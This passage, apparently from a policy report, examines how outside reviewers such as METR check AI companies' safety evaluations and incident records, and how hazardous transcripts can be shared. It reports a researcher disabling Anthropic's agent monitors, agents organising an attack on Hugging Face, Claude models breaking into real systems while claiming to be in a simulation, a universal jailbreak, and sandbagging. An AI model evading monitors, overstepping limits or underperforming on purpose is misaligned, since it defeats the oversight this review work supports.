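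The clearest gain over a record review was in the evidence on monitoring. A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic, playing a misbehaving model and trying to evade the software that monitors the company's agents. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, but monitors that could also have read the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the attempt almost immediately. Since current models do their hard thinking in a chain of thought that monitors can read, METR judged that such an attack would be very difficult for them. Less than a year earlier, METR had relied on Anthropic's own evidence of how accurate its monitors were, which probably would not have shown how easily a skilled person could switch them off.

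Even this report depended on company statements. The companies said they had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible, and METR used information they supplied about model architecture to argue that long chains of reasoning must appear in the text. METR's progress report lists the findings but no changes the companies made in response.

### Incomplete records in two incident investigations

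OpenAI's first set of records on the Hugging Face attack was too narrow. The company gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the break-in. These were useful for studying the attack but less useful for learning how the agents had come to organise it. After the investigators pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited them back and supplied 1,196 transcripts from agents that had used the message board, including some the investigators already had.

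Wijk and colleagues then tested whether the larger set was complete. They picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. From this, they estimated that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95 percent of the relevant messages. Many of the transcripts had pieces missing, so they could read only a little over 90 percent of the activity. The check worked because the message board gave them a second record of the same events, which an evaluator who receives only transcripts from ordinary tests does not have.

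Here, OpenAI made changes to the evidence it supplied. Its own report on the incident drew partly on the investigators' work, but the investigators did not check the report's claims.

Anthropic found an error in its own search for incidents while preparing records for METR, before METR had investigated anything. In July 2026, the company disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It had searched roughly 141,000 transcripts for such cases. In August, staff assembling transcripts for METR noticed a set that the search had missed. It contained a fourth incident, from January (Anthropic, 2026).

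Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated filter flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is reassuring, but Claude was reviewing the conduct of Claude models, and the search could still have missed unfamiliar kinds of incidents.

Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July, it had described them as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It later reran Claude Mythos 5 from points partway through its transcript, adding stronger signs that the systems were real. The model more readily acknowledged possible harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to recklessness and biased reasoning, and admits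 that it should not have relied so heavily on Claude's stated beliefs.

An outside reader of the original transcripts could easily have made the same mistake. Some of Anthropic's monitors did, because they accepted the model's reasoning that the attack was simulated. Correcting the mistake took both a closer reading and experiments on the model. The Hugging Face investigators could not run such experiments on the main model in their case. Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript and agreed to an eight-week investigation by METR, which the two organizations can extend. METR may read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who are free to share confidential information.

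### The August 2026 risk report

In November 2026, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic and a review of the company's public statements about it. METR had much more access than in the 2025 pilot. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

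METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but said that those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR had read a private version of the report, in which Anthropic was less certain than in the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

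The public sentence matched Anthropic's central estimate, so it was not false. But readers could not tell from it how close the estimate was to 2, or that Anthropic thought the true value might be higher. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". By then, the original wording had been public for more than two months.

Even with this much access, METR could not determine how fast Anthropic was progressing. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. Bot Mutiny reports that the main benchmark index gave a multiple of 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies'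 models gave 1.4. METR writes that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's researchers were also unsure how to read it. Anthropic's redactions make it hard for outsiders to interpret the evidence themselves.

### How much credit does sharing deserve?

Five of the corrections are specific enough to trace.

| Error or gap | How it came to light | Effect on the apparent risk |
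|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's early version of ProtocolQA overestimated performance | METR asked for extra checks on the test | Too high |
| Anthropic called the training pressure on the chain of thought negligible | METR asked for details of a checklist answer | Too low |
| Anthropic's SHADE-Arena score was probably too high | Anthropic told METR during the review | Too high |
| Anthropic counted a missing survey answer as reassuring | METR asked about the follow-ups | Too low |
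| Anthropic's search missed an incident | Staff assembled transcripts for METR | Too low |

The errors went in both directions, which suggests that many were ordinary mistakes rather than attempts to make a model look safe. Most were found because someone asked a question about methods or had to prepare an answer. Only finding the missed incident clearly depended on transcripts, and Anthropic's own staff found it. This may be partly because METR received far more written argument than raw test records in the early reviews of Anthropic's reports. OpenAI supplied over a thousand transcripts after the Hugging Face attack, and those were essential.

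It is harder to say how many of these errors would have survived without METR's review. Anthropic's internal team reviewed both sabotage reports at about the same time, and OpenAI had other outside reviewers for gpt-oss. Nobody has compared similar reports with and without an outside review. A company could get better evidence by planting errors in its records and counting how many a reviewer finds. METR recommended that Anthropic test its own review processes in a similar way, by having people try to defeat them.

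The companies also chose to take part, and they usually helped decide what METR could examine. A company with more to hide has less reason to invite a reviewer, so we may learn little from these cases about how reviews would go at other companies. Depending on invitations can also affect the reviewer. In the Hugging Face report, Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they were aware they might discourage companies from bringing in outsiders again, and that this influenced some of their drafting and editing decisions. They stand by their conclusions.

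The corrections also don't show how many errors remain. When Anthropic disclosed the problems with SHADE-Arena, METR became slightly less worried about that result, because the model had probably done worse than reported. But METR also thought it slightly more likely that Anthropic's other experiments had undetected problems.

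## What hazardous information can evaluation records contain?

Much of what METR read was not public, partly because the companies thought it could help someone cause harm. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. The definition excludes false information, and transcripts can contain a lot of it. When experts planned attacks with Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that some of the model's quantities were wrong by a factor of ten or more and that some yields and doses were guesses. An attacker who trusted such a plan would probably fail. However, test records often include the experts' comments, which could help a reader work out which parts to trust.

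Deleting a few details may not make a record safe, because data is only one of the hazards Bostrom describes. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general approach that a skilled person can develop without the specifics. An attention hazard comes from pointing out a promising option, even if everything about it is already public, because an attacker would otherwise have to search through a huge number of options. If a company blacks out every sequence and quantity in a successful run, a reader may still learn which approach the model took and that experts thought it would work. Bostrom also warns that clumsy secrecy can lead people to infer that the hidden material is valuable.

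### What a transcript can give away

Charnock and colleagues worry that evaluation records may contain details of specific pathogens, scaffolding methods and weaknesses in safeguards. Tests of hacking skill can also reveal unfixed software flaws.

Transcripts contain details about pathogens because evaluators ask for them. The attack scenarios that experts developed with Mythos 5.1 are probably more sensitive than the automated tests, since the experts rated the scenarios as largely feasible. People with some laboratory training could make the most use of such records because they could correct many of the remaining mistakes.

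A transcript can also reveal scaffolding, because it records the model's instructions, tools and retries. Scaffolding that makes a model more capable in a safety test may do the same for an attacker, and anyone with access to a similar model could copy it. Rival companies would also find it useful, so the same passage can be both dangerous and commercially sensitive.

Records of safeguard tests contain attempts to get past a model's protections, including the ones that worked. The universal jailbreak that AISI found for GPT-5.5 would have been useful to anyone with access to the model who wanted help with a cyberattack. ISED warns that publishing everything about such a test would give the public "a step-by-step adversarial playbook".

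Transcripts can reveal unpatched flaws because some hacking tests use real software. For example, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 on version 147 of the Firefox browser. If a model discovers a new flaw during a test, the transcript may contain working instructions for exploiting it. The Hugging Face transcripts also recorded a working attack on the company's servers. Criminals could use such a record until the software's developers fix the flaw and users install the fix.

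Some of these dangers fade faster than others. A company can block a jailbreak or retire the model, although the same jailbreak may work on other models. A software flaw is no longer useful to attackers once users have installed the fix. Facts about a pathogen can remain dangerous for longer because they stay true.

### Records from models without safeguards

The transcripts most useful for checking a claim about capability are often the most sensitive. A transcript of a refusal is fairly harmless but gives a reviewer little evidence of what the model can do. Tests of a helpful-only model, like those Anthropic ran for Mythos 5.1, provide better evidence, but their transcripts contain the full answers that safeguards would normally keep from users.

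Evaluation records may need protection even when they support a claim that a model can't complete a dangerous task. Most of the transcripts will end in failure, but the model may complete most of the task first, and an expert's note on what went wrong could supply the missing step.

A transcript is still less dangerous than the model that produced it. Charnock and colleagues point out that a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model to help carry out a cyberattack. The evaluator can ask the model anything, while a transcript only covers what the testers asked. If a company already lets an evaluator use a helpful-only model, also sharing transcripts of its own tests on the same subject probably adds little danger.

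### Estimating the added danger

A company that calls a transcript hazardous has not yet shown how much danger would come from sharing it. A rough estimate needs the chance that the transcript reaches someone who would misuse it, and the help it would give that person beyond what they could already get:

added danger = P × (S₁ − S₀) × H

Here P is the chance that the transcript reaches an attacker. S₁ is the attacker's chance of success with the transcript, and S₀ is their chance without it, using public information and released models. H is the harm a successful attack would do.

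As an invented example, suppose a transcript would raise an attacker's chance of success from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it leaks from an evaluator to that attacker. Sharing it with the evaluator then adds a one-in-a-million chance of a successful attack. If the attack would kill ten million people, that is 10 additional deaths on average. If the company publishes the transcript, the attacker will almost certainly get it, and the average rises to about 10,000 deaths, or more if several attackers read it. A record can therefore be far too dangerous to publish but still reasonable to show to one careful evaluator, especially if the review might catch a false safety claim.

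S₀ is hard to estimate. If a released model gives the same answer to anyone who asks, the transcript adds little, except perhaps by drawing attention to the answer. If the released model refuses, S₀ depends on whether the attacker can get around the refusal or retrain a downloadable model to answer. S₀ also rises as released models improve, so an old transcript may become less dangerous.

Other companies' disclosures affect S₀ too. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) distinguishes marginal risk, which is what the company's systems add to the risk from other developers' systems, from absolute risk, which is what the world would face if every developer had similar models and practices. The distinction matters for transcripts because ten companies could each publish one that adds little to what is already public, but the ten together could make an attack much easier.

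### How likely is misuse?

In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had mistakenly left its human feedback platforms without the filters meant to stop models from helping with biological weapons between May 2025 and April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Roughly 50,000 people had access to the platforms, and they generated about 133 million exchanges. Many of the vendors that vetted these people could not have screened out even an attacker with basic skills.

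Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything these people had written. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, but all except 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful answers. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have served a harmless or a harmful purpose.

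If the search would have caught any misuse, the formula for clean samples gives an upper bound on the misuse rate of about 1 person in 17,000 over those eleven months. That is reassuring about weakly vetted people, and a company could vet evaluators more carefully. But the bound depends heavily on how well one AI model searched a huge number of messages.

Access rules can also fail without anyone trying to build a weapon. The Next Web reports that a few contractors exploited a flaw to use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they could reach Mythos Preview without the filters that block dangerous biology. Some people do intend harm, and Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) lists biological misuse among the kinds of activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

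### How much would the information help?

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best public evidence on how much AI helps beginners in a laboratory. In this randomised trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone over eight weeks in summer 2025 on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use the internet, while the other could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters off.

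Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). Chance could easily explain that difference, but so few people succeeded that the trial could also have missed a real benefit. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial like this would have detected it only about 36 percent of the time.

Hong and colleagues then combined the results of all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The group with AI also did better on 21 of the 22 steps they tracked. In the invented example above, the transcript doubled the attacker's chance of success, which is within the 95% interval.

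The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI companies, helped fund the trial and had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. This warrants some caution, but the funders had no authority over the design. The researchers registered their main outcome in advance and assessed the samples without knowing which group they came from.

A transcript could give less help than the models in the trial, because someone with only a transcript can't ask about a failed experiment. Participants with AI sent an average of 23 prompts a day, and 60 percent uploaded images for the models to analyse. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, which suggests that some laboratory skills are hard to learn from text.

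A transcript could also be more helpful in some ways. The models often gave participants wrong genetic sequences and reagents, and Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know which answers to doubt or what to ask next. In an expert tester's record, the expert has already asked the questions, and the scores and comments help separate good answers from bad ones.

The trial is also weak evidence about newer models and more skilled attackers. Its participants had access to Claude Opus 4, and in 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that this model would give significant biological help. The trial is consistent with that judgement, since its upper estimate was a factor of 2.6. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 could not yet help well-resourced groups produce new weapons. By the summer, Anthropic thought Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced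 attackers. It treats Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities.

These are cautious judgements based on tests and expert ratings, and the trial suggests that good test scores can overstate how much a model helps a novice in the lab. But the trial did not include trained people, and Hong and colleagues warn against using it to estimate the worst-case risk. A transcript from a mid-2025 model probably adds little for novices, but it would be unwise to assume the same of a helpful-only Mythos 5 transcript used by a trained team.

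A model can fall short of CB-2, Anthropic's threshold for new weapons, and still produce transcripts that would significantly help an attacker. The Next Web reports that the threshold used to apply to AI that could "significantly help" attackers, and now applies to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts.

### Trade secrets and spoiled tests

Some harms from disclosure are unrelated to weapons. Bostrom distinguishes an enemy hazard, in which information makes an enemy more dangerous, from an intellectual property hazard, in which a firm loses its advantage to a competitor. The firm bears the loss from an intellectual property hazard, and the public may even gain from the extra competition.

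Evaluation records can reveal how a company trained its model or built its harness. A rival could also use the raw chain of thought to train a model to reason in the same way. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation, and Anthropic lists it in its threat report alongside biological misuse. Charnock and colleagues add that evaluators who work with several companies could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. A rival would probably need many transcripts for distillation, so letting an evaluator read a few hundred on the company's own computers is much less risky than publishing thousands.

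Leaked test questions can contaminate later models' training data and make the test unreliable. ISED warns that holding back a small share of the questions won't help much, because developers can use the published ones to generate similar training material.

Tests can leak even when outsiders aren't involved. Before publishing its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic had Claude Mythos 5 review a draft and gave the model access to internal documents. According to The Next Web, the review noted that some evaluations had leaked into training data and that a mechanism for excluding data had failed repeatedly.

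### Is "hazard" a cover for secrecy?

A company can black out a passage because it would help an attacker, help a rival or embarrass the company, and an outside reader often can't tell which. Charnock and colleagues include reputational damage in their discussion of security risks. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6 gives both misuse and commercial sensitivity as grounds for redaction. The table of contents in Anthropic's February risk report lists one appendix only as "[Appendix redacted]", so a reader of that page can't tell what the appendix is about.

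Anthropic also redacted an entire incident from its August report. The review by Mythos 5 rated the incident among the most informative about the model's alignment and argued that the company could have published a more abstract account. Anthropic called the review's criticisms fair but published the report without such an account.

Some of the missing information would not help an attacker. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment based on public evidence, agreed that the model probably falls short of CB-2, but the reviewers suspected that one test of biological design had understated the model's ability. They estimated that human participants had two to ten times the resources of the model, whose one-million-token budget was worth about $50. They asked Anthropic to raise the budget, show how the score changed with it, or justify the limit. A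 graph of scores against budgets would not help anyone make a weapon, though Anthropic may never have run the test with a larger budget.

Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* describes a similar problem with the companies' model cards. Benchmarks usually come with example questions, but readers had too little information about the other biological tests to tell what the results meant.

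The companies reply, through the Frontier Model Forum, that some secrecy is necessary. The Forum argues that outside assessors should get only the minimum information they need, and that companies should protect intellectual property such as training data and model weights. It also says outsiders may be unable to repeat a test exactly if the test's techniques would reveal sensitive information or depend on trade secrets.

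Safety and commercial motives can also be hard to separate. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on those models' system card, discusses Anthropic's limits on using them to develop other frontier models. It suggests that the company's motives are a mix of the two ("a little from column A, a little from column B") and considers them legitimate.

Independent critics sometimes withhold details too. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz doubts one of the company's arguments about engineered misalignment but prefers not to discuss the details in public. Mowshowitz is not protecting Anthropic's trade secrets, which makes the concern that the details could be hazardous more convincing.

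Publication can also make records less candid. Bostrom cites a study that found evidence of less dissent among members of the US Federal Reserve's policy committee after the Fed began publishing detailed transcripts of their meetings. Staff at an AI company might likewise write less frankly about a worrying test if they expected the public to read their comments.

Anthropic's best answer to the suspicion that it redacts text for commercial or reputational reasons is to give some outside reviewers the unredacted text and ask them whether the redactions are appropriate. A company that worries only that a passage could help attackers should be willing to show it to a biosecurity organisation that has strong security and no competing product. If the company refuses, and cost and time are not the obstacle, commercial or reputational reasons become a more likely explanation. SecureBio has had this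 kind of access for one of Anthropic's risk reports, but the outside reviewers of the Mythos 5.1 decision found no sign of a similar check on its biological evidence.

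## How can evaluators check sensitive records without spreading them?

The risk of showing an evaluator a hazardous transcript depends on what the evaluator receives and where they read it. Most precautions against leaks also make some checks harder.

### Redaction

Redaction is the simplest precaution. It works better against data hazards, such as genetic sequences, than against idea hazards. Readers can't check any claim that depends on the redacted text, so they need someone who has seen both versions to judge the cuts.

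METR did this for Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on sabotage. Anthropic gave it the full text and the edited one and asked it to comment publicly on the planned redactions. METR used four criteria:

- **Scope:** what kind of material the company removed, and how much.
- **Justification:** whether METR agreed with the reasons the company gave in public.
- **Balance:** whether the cuts struck a reasonable balance between the company's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency.
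- **Materiality:** whether any of the missing text mattered to METR's disagreements with the report.

METR found the redactions relatively small in scope. Anthropic had removed technical details of how it filters training data and trains its models, how its models differ between generations, and how far some internal research had progressed. Anthropic said publicly that it did this to prevent misuse and protect commercially sensitive information. METR agreed that these reasons covered the removed text and that competitors could plausibly have benefited from it. METR thought that publishing any of these passages would, on balance, have done little for transparency or safety, or would have been harmful.

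Two of the cuts were material to METR's assessment. One removed the estimate of effective compute behind Anthropic's claim that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than its predecessor. The other removed details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4, which METR needed to judge whether the report's conclusions also applied to the newer model. METR thought both cuts were appropriate but asked Anthropic to summarise what was missing. Readers of the final report therefore learned that Anthropic had shared this evidence with METR, but they did not see the figures. METR had to rely on Anthropic for the compute estimate, which it could not verify, and the public had to rely on METR's review.

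Anthropic also marked each place where it had removed text. If a company says only that it has "removed some sensitive details", readers can't tell which pages are affected. If a paragraph on training data has a mark, readers know that its argument is incomplete and can infer that the unmarked arguments are whole. Only someone with the full text can confirm that there are no unmarked cuts, and METR confirmed this for the pilot report.

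METR applied the same criteria to the report on Opus 4.6 in March 2026. Anthropic had redacted five passages and explained each redaction in a footnote. It said four of the redactions protected intellectual property, although METR noted that one of those passages was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property. Anthropic said the fifth was for public safety, and METR would have added "operational security" as a reason. METR also thought Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside. The redacted text had little influence on its conclusions.

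These criteria cover only what a company writes down and then removes. Anthropic told METR about the problems with its SHADE-Arena experiments in private messages, so there was no passage to redact. METR did not review whether Anthropic should have included such information in the report, though METR disclosed these problems in its own review.

METR now puts a short statement about redactions at the top of its reviews. The one in *Frontier Risk Report* (2026) says that the four companies redacted nothing important to the conclusions except where the text notes it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, state that Anthropic could have redacted any part of their review but redacted nothing. But they had read only Anthropic's internal report, so they had little other confidential evidence to reveal.

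In the assessment METR published in November 2026, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to withhold "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR responded with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but found some of the cuts hard to describe without revealing the removed information. Readers have to trust METR on most of the evidence, whereas in the 2025 review they could follow nearly all of the argument and had to trust METR on two points. The change is probably due in part to METR's deeper access, which gave it more confidential information to leave out.

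### Limited accounts, logs and agreements

Under least privilege, each evaluator can open only the records their task requires. Charnock and colleagues suggest combining this with temporary accounts that expire automatically. Someone who steals a password can then see only a small part of the records for a short time. Least privilege also limits the trade secrets an evaluator might carry from one company to another.

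METR limits access to sensitive records even among its own staff. METR (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality and the use of a code name for each unreleased model, such as "playful-panda". Only the researchers evaluating a model can read its outputs. New employees also practise answering awkward questions, because even confirming that METR does not have access to something can reveal what it does have.

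Keeping sensitive records separate limits what a breach can expose, but two security incidents in 2026 show that this depends on sorting the records correctly. In March, an attacker stole a key from a METR researcher's personal server and used about $600,000 worth of credits for public models over three weeks. The researcher had no access to sensitive data, so the attacker got none. In May, METR accidentally introduced a flaw in its public transcript viewer that could have exposed unpublished records. The viewer's database was supposed to contain only material from non-sensitive models, but some sensitive transcripts had been stored there by mistake. An outside security researcher found and reported the flaw. Hackers had probed the same service while trying to break into METR, but METR (2026) found no sign that they had discovered the flaw or read any private data. METR has since separated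 its public services from its internal systems.

Least privilege makes it harder to follow up on unexpected findings, because the company has to decide which records an evaluator needs before the evaluator knows what is in them. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI's first set of transcripts was too narrow to explain how the agents had organised themselves. Short-lived accounts also make follow-up harder. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. An evaluator could work around some of these limits with a complete list of the records, even without their contents, and the right to ask for more.

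An audit trail is a log of who connected to a system, which files they opened and what they did. It can help trace a leak and may deter one, though it can't stop an evaluator from memorising a passage. It could also confirm which transcripts an evaluator opened before giving an opinion. But a company watching the log can see what the evaluator suspects and prepare an answer. Having a third party hold the log would avoid this.

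A non-disclosure agreement is a contract that forbids the evaluator from sharing what they learn. It deters leaks by people who fear being sued, but it doesn't protect the records from theft. An overly broad agreement can also prevent the evaluator from publishing a worrying finding that contains no hazardous information.

### Reading on the company's premises

A company can also keep the records in its own building and have evaluators read them on its devices. Charnock and colleagues point to review rooms, escorts and background checks, which other industries use routinely. If no copy leaves the building, an evaluator can't repeat METR's mistake of putting one in the wrong database.

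*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) called on-site evaluation "the preferred but currently unfeasible format". It is mainly about evaluators who examine a model's internals, which is more demanding than reading its transcripts. Reading records on site has since proved feasible. The Hugging Face investigators, for example, did so over six days at OpenAI's offices.

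The main drawback is that evaluators have less control over their tools. They need the company's permission to install their own software, and they can't send the transcripts to a rival company's model for a second opinion. This matters when there are too many transcripts to read without a model's help. The Hugging Face investigators relied on an OpenAI model to analyse the conduct of OpenAI's agents. A company could reduce this problem by running another developer's downloadable model on its own computers.

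On-site work also takes up the company's time. Charnock and colleagues warn that companies may have few staff who know how to run such safeguards, and suggest appointing one person to coordinate each evaluation.

### Specialists for biological records

Companies can restrict the most dangerous biological transcripts to vetted specialists or a government institute. Fewer people then read them, and experts may learn less from a transcript than other readers would because they already know much of what is in it. But an expert who wanted to misuse a transcript could correct the model's mistakes, so vetting and secure rooms still matter.

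Expertise is another reason to divide the work. METR has said it lacks expertise in areas such as biology, and Anthropic has engaged SecureBio as a separate evaluator. Anthropic also says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate. However, so few people are qualified that it may be hard to find a second expert to challenge the first. A biologist may also miss a reward hack that an AI evaluator would recognise. The two could read the transcripts together, or the biologist could remove the dangerous details before passing the transcripts on.

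### Secure enclaves

All of these measures require someone to read the records. A secure enclave lets a computer run a test on confidential material and release only the result. The enclave is a sealed-off part of the computer with encrypted memory, so even the machine's owner can't look inside. Irregular, which has published a paper with Anthropic on the technique, says the model works on unencrypted data inside the enclave but can't be seen from outside.

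Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a way for a company and an auditor to run a test together without trusting each other. The company wants to keep its model's weights secret. The auditor wants to keep the questions secret, so that the company can't train the model on them. The procedure has five steps:

1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the questions and on the code that will run and mark the test.
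2. An enclave starts from published software. Its chip signs a certificate identifying that software, which both sides check.
3. The company sends the weights, and the auditor sends the questions and code. Both encrypt their files so that only the enclave can open them.
4. The enclave runs the test and produces one overall result.
5. The chip signs a second certificate linking the result to hashes of the model, questions and code. The enclave adds it to a public log.

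Outsiders get a score and a certificate. If the company later serves the model from an enclave too, users can check that the released version is the one that was tested.

Schnabl and colleagues tried the method on Amazon's cloud with a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1 and 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on ordinary processors without one, and $0.12 on a graphics chip, the usual hardware for running AI models. Using the enclave thus cost roughly twice as much as using ordinary processors alone, and about 48 times as much as using a graphics chip. The enclave processed 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on the graphics chip. At the enclave's speed, generating the 100 million tokens that UK AISI allowed in its largest cyber test would take almost 21 months.

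They expect enclaves on graphics chips to cut the overhead to as little as fivefold. But in 2025 such enclaves could not span several chips, so the largest models would not fit in them. Charnock and colleagues add that existing enclave systems required all parties to be online at once.

Both sides also have to trust the maker of the enclave, which was Amazon in this prototype. Running the test on several makers' hardware and comparing the results would make a false result less likely. It would also make a leak more likely, because one broken enclave would be enough to expose the weights and questions.

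If an enclave releases only a score, nobody can see how the model passed, which is also the weakness of a table of results. The auditor's code could also search the transcripts inside the enclave and report the number of refusals, time-outs and suspected reward hacks. But nobody could read the unflagged transcripts to check what the search had missed, and every extra detail in the output could reveal some of the confidential information.

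### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a calculation gave a certain result without revealing its secret inputs. Unlike an enclave, it doesn't require trusting a chip maker. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a prototype that can prove which model produced a response.

The company first publishes a short string, much like a hash, that commits it to one set of model weights. When the evaluator sends a prompt, the company runs the model and returns the response with a proof that it used those weights. The evaluator's computer checks the proof against the published string, and the check should fail if the company used another model. Neither the string nor the proof reveals the weights.

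In FlashProve, the evaluator reads the response. A company could in principle use the same kind of mathematics to hide the response as well. It would commit to its transcripts and prove that a published marking program, applied to them, gives, say, 40 passes out of 100. The evaluator would learn the score without learning anything about the biology.

*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives the overhead of proving inference as 70 to 95 times. (MoE, or "mixture of experts", models use only part of their network for each token.) Outside reviewers valued the token budget in one test of Mythos 5.1 at about $50 per attempt. If cost rises in proportion to the overhead, proving one such attempt would cost roughly $3,500 to $4,750. A company could afford that for a few randomly chosen runs but probably wouldn't do it for thousands.

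A proof of the model's calculations also doesn't cover the rest of an agent's test. The proof can still be valid if a tool returns a false result or a file is missing, because the model did produce its output from the input it received.

### A correct run of a bad test

Enclaves and proofs can show that a particular model took a particular test and got the stated score, but not that the test measures the danger the claim is about. A certificate that links the score to a hash of the answer key will be valid even if the key is wrong.

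Schnabl and colleagues, for example, had to compress the model to fit it into their prototype's enclave, where it scored 51.4 percent on a test of general knowledge. The uncompressed model scored 58.9 percent on a graphics chip, where it could also take in longer texts. The certificate for the lower score would be genuine, but anyone who took it as a measure of the full model would underestimate its abilities. A tight token budget or a missing tool would have the same effect.

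The auditor and regulator can catch some of these problems when they agree on the questions and code. They can't foresee everything the model will do during the test, and a model that deliberately gives wrong answers will get a valid certificate for its low score, so someone still has to read at least some transcripts.

### One biological test for three audiences

In a hypothetical test, a model without safeguards has to plan 100 separate laboratory tasks involving a dangerous pathogen. The company's threshold is a 50% pass rate. The model passes 38 tasks, with a 95% interval of about 28% to 48%, and the company claims the model is below the threshold.

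Two specialists from a biosecurity organisation read all 100 transcripts on the company's computers. They find that the marking program failed four plans that would probably work and passed two that would not. The program also counted six other runs as failures although the model was still making progress when it ran out of tokens. The specialists label every run and write a short explanation of each change.

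A general evaluator then receives a table of the labels, scores and token counts, along with excerpts that omit the pathogen's name, the methods and the quantities. The company numbers the runs in random order instead of naming the laboratory work in each, since a list of what the model did well could point an attacker to the most promising approach. If the company hashed each passage separately beforehand, the evaluator can also check that the excerpts come from the transcripts the specialists read.

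The evaluator recounts the passes and gets 40. If the six unfinished runs count as failures, the score is 40 percent and the interval still ends just below 50 percent. If the evaluator leaves them out, the score is 40 out of 94, or 43 percent, and the interval runs from 33 to 53 percent. The claim now depends on how those six runs are counted, and the company could repeat them with a larger budget.

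The public gets the method, both intervals and the reviewers' conclusion that the company should repeat those runs before it makes the claim.

| Audience | What they can verify | What they take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Vetted specialists | Whether the plans would probably work, whether the marking was right, and how each run ended | That the records are genuine and complete |
| General evaluator | The counts, the intervals, the treatment of unfinished runs, and whether the excerpts fit their labels | The same, plus the specialists' judgement of the biology |
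| Public | Whether the test suits the claim, and whether the conclusion follows from the published numbers | All of the above, plus the counts and the reviewers' honesty |

The general evaluator and the public depend on the specialists' judgement that the four rejected plans would work. The company could ask a third specialist to label 20 random transcripts and the six that the first two re-marked, without showing that specialist the earlier labels. The general evaluator could then compare the two sets of labels without reading any of the biology.

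## Who decides what evaluators may see and publish?

The public learns about a review only from what the reviewers publish, so it matters whether the company could have blocked publication. In November 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with outside evaluators who test its models before release. The evaluators could use their work in non-commercial research publications only if OpenAI first reviewed the text and approved it in writing.

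The contracts defined confidential information broadly, to include unreleased models, their outputs and whatever an evaluator produced by using them. A model counted as unreleased if the public couldn't use it by the planned publication date, so an evaluator who found a dangerous ability before release needed OpenAI's permission to warn the public. The contract terms were also confidential, so an evaluator couldn't freely tell readers what it had agreed to. In one excerpt, most confidentiality duties ended after two years, but those covering trade secrets did not.

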